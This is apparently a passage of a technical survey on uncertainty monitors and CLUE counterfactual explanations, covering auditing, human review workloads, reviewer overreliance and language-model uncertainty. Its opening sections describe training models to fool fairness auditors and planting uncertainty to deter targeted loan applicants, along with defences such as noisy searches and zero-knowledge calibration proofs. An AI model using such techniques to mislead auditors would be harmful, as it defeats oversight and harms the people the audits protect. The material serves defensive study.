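### Training a model to mislead the auditor

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that such training can work. Its simulated auditor checks fairness by comparing two groups' average distance to a counterfactual that receives a favorable decision. In one test on US crime data, the averages were 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. But making the same small change to the second group's records cut that group's average to 1.8. The model was almost as accurate as an ordinary one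 (80.9% versus 81.2%).

Across two data sets and four explanation methods, this hidden advantage made a favorable decision about 2 to 20 times closer. All four methods start at the input and improve the counterfactual step by step, so they can stop at a local minimum that is far from the best one. Training can shape the model so that the search leads to a distant minimum from the ordinary input and a much closer one from the slightly changed input.

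CLUE's objective also has several local minima, so it may have the same weakness. However, Slack and colleagues tested only explanations of predictions, and no one seems to have published a test of such an attack on CLUE.

The most effective defense tested was to add random noise to the input before the search. This reduced the advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, but the model trained under this defense was only 75.3% accurate. Starting the search from entirely random points left an advantage of 3.4 to 4.3 times. Using fewer features in the search or a smaller model also helped, but cutting the model to a quarter of its parameters lowered accuracy from 80% to about 72%.

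An auditor can run the search on held-out cases from several noisy starting points, and investigate any case where small changes to the input lead to very different distances. Keeping the cases and the noise secret helps. Even then, an auditor using random noise may miss an advantage that depends on one specific change, especially when there are many features.

### Uncertainty planted to turn people away

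The owner of an uncertainty monitor can also use it to justify not making a decision. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to deter certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for these applicants, so that they are sent to a long and demanding review.

In the credit experiment, the targets were borrowers under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The model was trained to give the correct answer a probability of 60% for these borrowers. That corresponds to an entropy of 0.673 nats, which is high enough to trigger the monitor in the running example. The model still classified 93.7% of this group correctly, compared with 93.6% before, so an accuracy check would not reveal a problem.

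A counterfactual could expose the scheme, because an applicant can leave the targeted group by failing any one of its three conditions. But the lender could show only the counterfactual that raises the credit score to 600, which sounds like ordinary financial advice.

#### The cryptographic check

A model that is right 94% of the time shouldn't be only 60% confident. Confidential Guardian looks for this mismatch by sorting reference cases into bins according to the model's confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin:

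ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The lender might refuse to hand over its model, or report false confidence values. A zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, addresses both problems. The lender commits to a model and proves that this model produced the probabilities for the reference cases. The lender then proves that the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns whether the model passed but nothing about its weights.

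The planted uncertainty raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.009 to 0.029 on the credit data and from 0.066 to 0.182 on CIFAR-100. In the bins at the targeted confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.114 on the credit data and 0.585 on CIFAR-100.

The overall CIFAR-100 figure needs some caution. The targets were pictures of willows, which made up 1% of the data, and changing the model's confidence on 1% of cases can raise the ECE by at most 0.02. The ECE actually rose by 0.116, so either the training also disturbed the model's confidence on other images, or the reference set contained a far higher share of willows. A more careful supplier might barely change the overall ECE, so it makes sense to check every bin.

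The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For a larger model that predicts age from photographs of faces, the proof would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000.

The check can work only if the reference set includes enough people from the targeted group. A random sample of 1,000 borrowers would contain about 22 of them, and an auditor who doesn't suspect that group has no reason to add more. A model can also be badly calibrated without anyone having manipulated it, so a failed check justifies an investigation but doesn't prove bad intent. The check also needs correct labels, and an unfamiliar input may not have one. A lender could therefore claim that the people it targets are unfamiliar inputs, and the auditor would have to test that claim separately.

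### When people act on the explanation

People who learn which feature would make a model confident may change that feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. Researchers who study strategic classification call this gaming. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that uses a model to screen software engineers. An applicant can raise their score by earning a master's degree or by using a tool that posts automatic daily updates to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only the degree makes the applicant a better engineer.

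An applicant can also legitimately reduce the model's uncertainty without any change in their actual situation, by supplying a missing document or a more accurate measurement. The operator should therefore check whether the new information is correct, as well as whether the applicant has improved.

#### How a monitor changes the incentive

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) analyzes people who can fake a feature but can't change its true value. In its main example, true values are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and people above 0 are qualified. Suppose acceptance is worth faking a shift of up to 1, but no more. If the classifier accepts everyone who reports at least 0, everyone between −1 and 0 reports 0, and this unqualified quarter of the population is accepted.

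Now suppose the classifier abstains when the reported value is between −1 and 1. People have to report 1 to be accepted. Those whose true values are between 0 and 1 do so, and they are qualified anyway. Those between −1 and 0 would have to fake too large a shift, so they report their true values and go to review. A wide zone of abstention can thus deter gaming, but it requires reviewing a quarter of the population.

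A narrower zone works less well. If the cut-off is 0.5, everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 reports exactly 0.5, and half of them are unqualified. An operator can look for such a cluster just past the monitor's threshold, but it isn't proof of gaming, because people who really improved may also have stopped once they passed the threshold. The deterrent also depends on faking being hard, and some of the features CLUE points to may take no effort to fake.

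#### Advice that leads to real improvement

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, calculate how people respond to a linear score with weights w:

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

Here a is the effort a person puts into each feature, C describes the costs, G describes how changing one feature affects the others, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The formula has no term for the effect on the person's true qualification. If opening dummy credit card accounts raises the score with little effort, people will do it, whether or not it makes them more likely to repay. The designer therefore has to choose weights that make real improvement worthwhile. In experiments on credit data, models that accounted for cause and effect gave people less reason to game the score.

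Gaming can also make the advice useless. If many applicants fake their GitHub activity, it stops predicting skill, and a retrained model may ignore it and reject the people who followed the advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues therefore recommend advising people to change only features that cause the outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, build this into the search for an action a:

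minimize cost(a) subject to P(qualified after a | x) ≥ t

Meeting this condition requires correct knowledge of what causes what, and neither ordinary counterfactuals nor CLUE's have to meet it. Antorán and colleagues explicitly make no causal assumptions, so CLUE's output shouldn't go to applicants as advice unless someone has checked which changes would really help them.

Checking for cheating also matters. In the simulations of *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), institutions that combined explanations with such checks led most populations toward real improvement. When almost all institutions offered neither, unqualified people went back to faking, which was easier than improving.

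An operator can test for gaming by checking how accurate the model's predictions are for people who reapply after an explanation. If the model is 95% confident about them but right about only 80%, while its confidence about first-time applicants matches its accuracy, many of them have probably changed the recorded feature without changing the fact it is supposed to reflect. For loans, the outcomes can take years to arrive, and the operator sees repayments only from people it accepted. In the meantime, it can check the documents of a random sample of returning applicants.

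## Running the monitor with human review

Even when nobody is trying to fool the monitor, somebody has to deal with its alarms. For a monitor that uses CLUE, the work could go in this order:

1. **Score.** Compute the entropy of every input, its reconstruction gap, and the distance from its code to the nearest familiar codes.
2. **Flag.** Raise an alarm if any of these exceeds its limit, and switch to a cautious response. A car approaching smoke can't wait several seconds for an explanation.
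3. **Explain.** Run δ-CLUE on the flagged input. Save the rebuilt input, the counterfactuals and their entropies.
4. **Route.** Send the case to someone who knows the data. Ask for a first judgment based on the original input alone, and only then show the explanation.
5. **Record.** Save both judgments, the scores, and the versions of the classifier and the VAE. Put a random sample of accepted inputs through the same review.
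6. **Retrain.** Use the confirmed cases to decide what data to collect, then set all the limits again.

### What each pattern suggests

In the table below, a gap or latent move could count as large if it exceeds the 95th percentile for familiar inputs.

| Gap | Search result | Likely meaning | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Confident after a small latent move | Ambiguous familiar input | (0.5, 0) | Choose a label or get a clearer input |
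| Large | Any | Content the VAE can't reproduce | (0.5, 3) | Look for what the VAE removed, and reject the input if it matters |
| Small | No confident counterfactual | Inconclusive | (0.5, 0) with λ_x = 0.5 | Search again with other settings, then decide without the explanation |
| Small, with a distant code | Any | Extreme values the VAE can copy | (10, 0) | Treat as unfamiliar |

A failed search is inconclusive because it may have failed for reasons unrelated to the input. The reading in the first row is the riskiest, since a VAE sometimes reconstructs an unfamiliar input well. These readings follow from how the method works, and nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers who use them make better decisions.

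### The load on reviewers

Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, 1,000 of them unfamiliar, and the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Suppose it also accepts 25.8% of the unfamiliar ones, which is the average FPR95 for the detector that Stoica and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 742 | 4,950 | 5,692 |
| Accepted | 258 | 94,050 | 94,308 |

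The detector catches almost three quarters of the unfamiliar inputs, but only 13% of its alarms are correct, because there are 99 familiar inputs for every unfamiliar one. If only 100 of the 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar, about 1.5% of the alarms would be correct.

CLUE explanations for all 5,692 alarms would take about 7.4 hours of computing at 4.68 seconds each. GLAM-CLUE, at 0.024 seconds each, would take a little over two minutes. Ley and colleagues measured these speeds on handwritten digits and warn that they may not hold for other models, since evaluating the Bayesian network takes most of the time. The detection rate comes from color photographs and a detector that doesn't use entropy. These totals therefore show only the rough scale of the work.

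The reviewers' time matters more than the computing time. At one minute per alarm, they would need 95 hours, so a faster explanation method would hardly change the total. Sorting the queue by reconstruction gap would help more, if large gaps really are more common among the unfamiliar inputs.

The 258 missed inputs are hard to find by sampling because they make up only 0.27% of the accepted inputs. A reviewer would have to check about 1,100 accepted inputs at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Part of the sample could come from accepted inputs whose gap or code was close to its limit, but a random part is still needed to estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses.

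### Setting the threshold and watching for drift

Accepting 95% of familiar inputs is a convention for comparing detectors, and an operator can choose a threshold that reflects the costs instead. Let r be the cost of a review, m the cost of accepting an unfamiliar input, and q the chance that a reviewer rejects an unfamiliar input. A review is worthwhile if

q × m × P(unfamiliar | x) > r

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a review and reviewers catch 80% of the unfamiliar inputs they see, the operator should flag any input with more than a 1.25% chance of being unfamiliar. To convert an entropy score into this probability, the operator can group past reviewed cases by score and calculate what share of each group was unfamiliar. The reviewed cases need to include accepted inputs, or there would be no data below the current threshold.

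The validation set also has to be large enough. With 1,000 familiar validation inputs, a threshold meant to flag 5% could easily flag from 3.6% to 6.4%, or about 3,600 to 6,300 false alarms in the example. With 10,000 validation inputs, the range narrows to about 4,500 to 5,400.

Familiar data can change after deployment. Suppose a replacement sensor adds 0.3 to feature 2 of every input in the running example. The typical input (2, 0) becomes (2, 0.3), and its entropy rises only from 0.090 to 0.093 nats. But the reconstruction gap of every familiar input rises from 0 to 0.3, so a daily chart of the average gap would show the change.

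Other kinds of drift make the model less certain about familiar inputs. If the false alarm rate doubled to 10%, reviewers would get 9,900 false alarms, and only 7% of all alarms would be correct. A rise in alarms could also mean that unfamiliar inputs have become more common, and the reviewers' recorded judgments are the best way to tell which has happened. Letting the threshold adjust itself to keep the number of alarms constant would be a mistake, because the monitor would then accept more unfamiliar inputs just when more were arriving. Only inputs that people have confirmed as familiar should be used to set a new threshold.

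The explanations can help with retraining. Ley and colleagues suggest using them to find regions where the training data are sparse, which may correspond to under-represented groups of people. If many alarms have similar latent moves, the operator can collect more real examples like the inputs that raised them. Flagged cases alone would make a skewed training set, so the operator can add the random sample of accepted inputs. Some confirmed unfamiliar inputs should stay out of training to test the next version of the monitor.

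### When the explanation reassures the reviewer

A flagged input is caught only if the reviewer rejects it. If convincing counterfactuals led reviewers to accept half of the 742 flagged unfamiliar inputs, another 371 would get through, more than the monitor missed. No published study seems to have tested this with CLUE and unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence has to come from studies of explanations of predictions.

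In the closest experiment, described in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive chest X-ray predictions, half of them wrong. They rated each prediction twice, once with traditional heatmaps and once with a counterfactual from which an autoencoder had removed the supposed disease. On a five-point scale, the counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15. Confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by a statistically insignificant 0.04, when ideally it would have fallen. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), the original paper on the method, says the result raises concerns about overconfidence.

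The counterfactuals exposed some errors. For example, when the classifier mistook an implanted port for a mass, the counterfactual made the mistake obvious by shrinking the port. This worked because the autoencoder could alter the port. If the decoder removes an unfamiliar object before the search begins, the reviewer gets no such clue unless the rebuilt image is also shown.

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from a study of seven therapists and ten lay people. Both groups relied too much on wrong AI outputs, but counterfactuals reduced this by 21% compared with highlighting important features. Lee and Chew add, in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that the counterfactuals took more mental effort, which a reviewer with 5,692 alarms to get through may not keep up.

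Greater trust does not show that people make better decisions. In *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, an early report of their study of crowd workers, Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) left the effect on decisions to future work. In the house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, 236 people could either estimate a price themselves or let the AI do it. Counterfactuals that gave ranges made them choose the AI more often, while single-point counterfactuals had no significant effect. When the experimenters hid three of the ten features, ranges no longer had this effect, but every group still chose the AI more than half the time.

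People don't reliably become more careful when an input is unfamiliar. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports that participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases in two tasks about predicting reoffending. Their agreement didn't fall in a third task, perhaps because the texts were too short for participants to judge without the AI.

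#### Explanations in words

Fluent explanations can make overreliance worse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, its prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points. Adding a language model's explanation increased the loss to 21.1 points. When the AI was right, the same kind of explanation helped the most.

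In a second experiment with a harder task, the 153 primary care physicians mostly resisted the AI's wrong suggestions. But when the AI gave language-model explanations, showing its answer first raised by 19 points the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. This is the main reason to ask reviewers for a judgment before showing them the counterfactual. Expertise alone may not be enough protection, since *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports misplaced reliance among 46 physicians.

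Other studies found that explanations helped. MCML, a machine-learning center in Munich, summarizes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which step-by-step explanations improved physicians' diagnoses by 7.2% compared with no explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment in which heatmaps improved AI-assisted radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points. Hiding explanations from reviewers would therefore be an overreaction.

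*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people found omissions the hardest errors to notice in written reasoning, which may be the most worrying finding for CLUE. If the decoder silently removes the unfamiliar feature, the counterfactual contains this kind of error, so marking the largest differences between the original and the rebuilt input would help.

The screen can also show a reason to reject the input, such as "the gap is larger than for 99% of familiar inputs". *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which reasons why an AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary supporting explanations did. To check whether this works, the operator can add inputs known to be unfamiliar to the queue and compare the reviewers' judgments before and after they see the explanation. The operator should stop showing counterfactuals if they lead reviewers to reject fewer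 of these inputs.

### What carries over to language models

CLUE needs an uncertainty score with a gradient and a generator that produces realistic inputs. Text makes both difficult because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), with nothing halfway between "felony" and "misdemeanor". *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) finds the uncertain steps in a model's reasoning by making small changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. But an altered embedding needn't correspond to any word, so a reviewer couldn't read it as a counterfactual.

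What to measure is also less obvious for a language model, because it produces a sequence instead of one label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one could explain the probability of a token, of the whole sequence, or of a correct answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) groups the available signals by source: the meanings of sampled answers, the token probabilities, the model's internal representations, or structural features such as attention.

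Semantic entropy belongs to the first group. It sorts several sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the resulting clusters. If six of ten answers give one date, three give another and one gives a third, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. Unlike token entropy, it isn't affected by differences in wording. However, the sampling and sorting steps leave no simple gradient for CLUE to use.

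It is also hard to define the boundaries of the training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) observes that large, mixed pretraining data make it hard to tell what a language model can generalize to. Researchers often use a substitute for the training distribution. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), for example, treats one set of science questions as familiar and questions about medicine or law as unfamiliar, although the pretraining data probably covered all of these subjects. This is a reasonable test for a system that should stay on one topic, but it doesn't show whether the monitor can detect requests unlike anything in pretraining.

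#### A model with a known training set

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, avoided this problem by training a small model entirely on Classical Chinese, so they knew everything in its training data. They gave it 92 prompts about real historical events and 92 about invented ones, and measured its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token | earlier tokens))

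Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability to the text. It averaged 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented ones. It was highest, at 132.8, for prompts that attached an invented action to a real event, such as a poet passing an imperial examination and then presenting the art of flying.

The averages differ clearly, but the individual scores overlap. If both groups were normally distributed with the reported spreads, the AUROC would be about 0.77. The threshold would also depend heavily on which text is used as familiar. General Classical Chinese prompts had an average perplexity of 229, far above the invented history's, so a monitor calibrated on them would accept most of the invented history. English text, with a perplexity of about 28,000, would be easy to catch.

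The model's expressions of uncertainty did not help identify unfamiliar questions. They appeared in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones, apparently because the classical texts use such phrases to be polite. Chen and colleagues call this difference suggestive, since it comes from successive snapshots of one training run. They then tested seven more models, in English and Japanese. Perplexity separated real from invented history in six of the eight models, but none of the eight expressed its uncertainty in words. All were small and had no training in how to answer users. Current assistants get such training, so their statements of uncertainty may be more informative.

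Those statements may still not help reviewers. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with 404 people in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but" reduced participants' agreement with the system and improved their accuracy. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes other research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

#### Counterfactuals written by the model

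A language model can write a counterfactual itself, without a gradient. Published tests of this mostly examine the model's answers, not its uncertainty. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked models to change a problem so that its answer would be different, then gave them the new problem. The models often didn't give the answer they had intended. One rewrote a math problem to make the answer 25, then answered 26. The result also depended on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation, so an auditor should test each counterfactual in a new one.

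Later results are better. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that leading models nearly always achieved the intended change when asked for a counterfactual. But a model that rewrites a whole patient record to get the answer "low risk" doesn't show which value mattered. Small, sensible-looking edits don't guarantee an accurate explanation either. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the prompting method that produced the smallest and most human-like edits didn't always produce the ones that best reflected the model's behavior.

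There seems to be no published version of CLUE for a language model's uncertainty. A simple version could use a second model to propose many rewrites of a request, measure the first model's semantic entropy on each, and keep the closest rewrite with low entropy. In the example of the poet who presented the art of flying, a good rewrite would delete the flying and keep the examination. The reviewer would need to see what the rewrite deleted, because the remaining sentence is true and ordinary. The search could also find a rewrite that lowers the entropy but keeps the invented event, and the method couldn't rule that out without a decoder like CLUE's.
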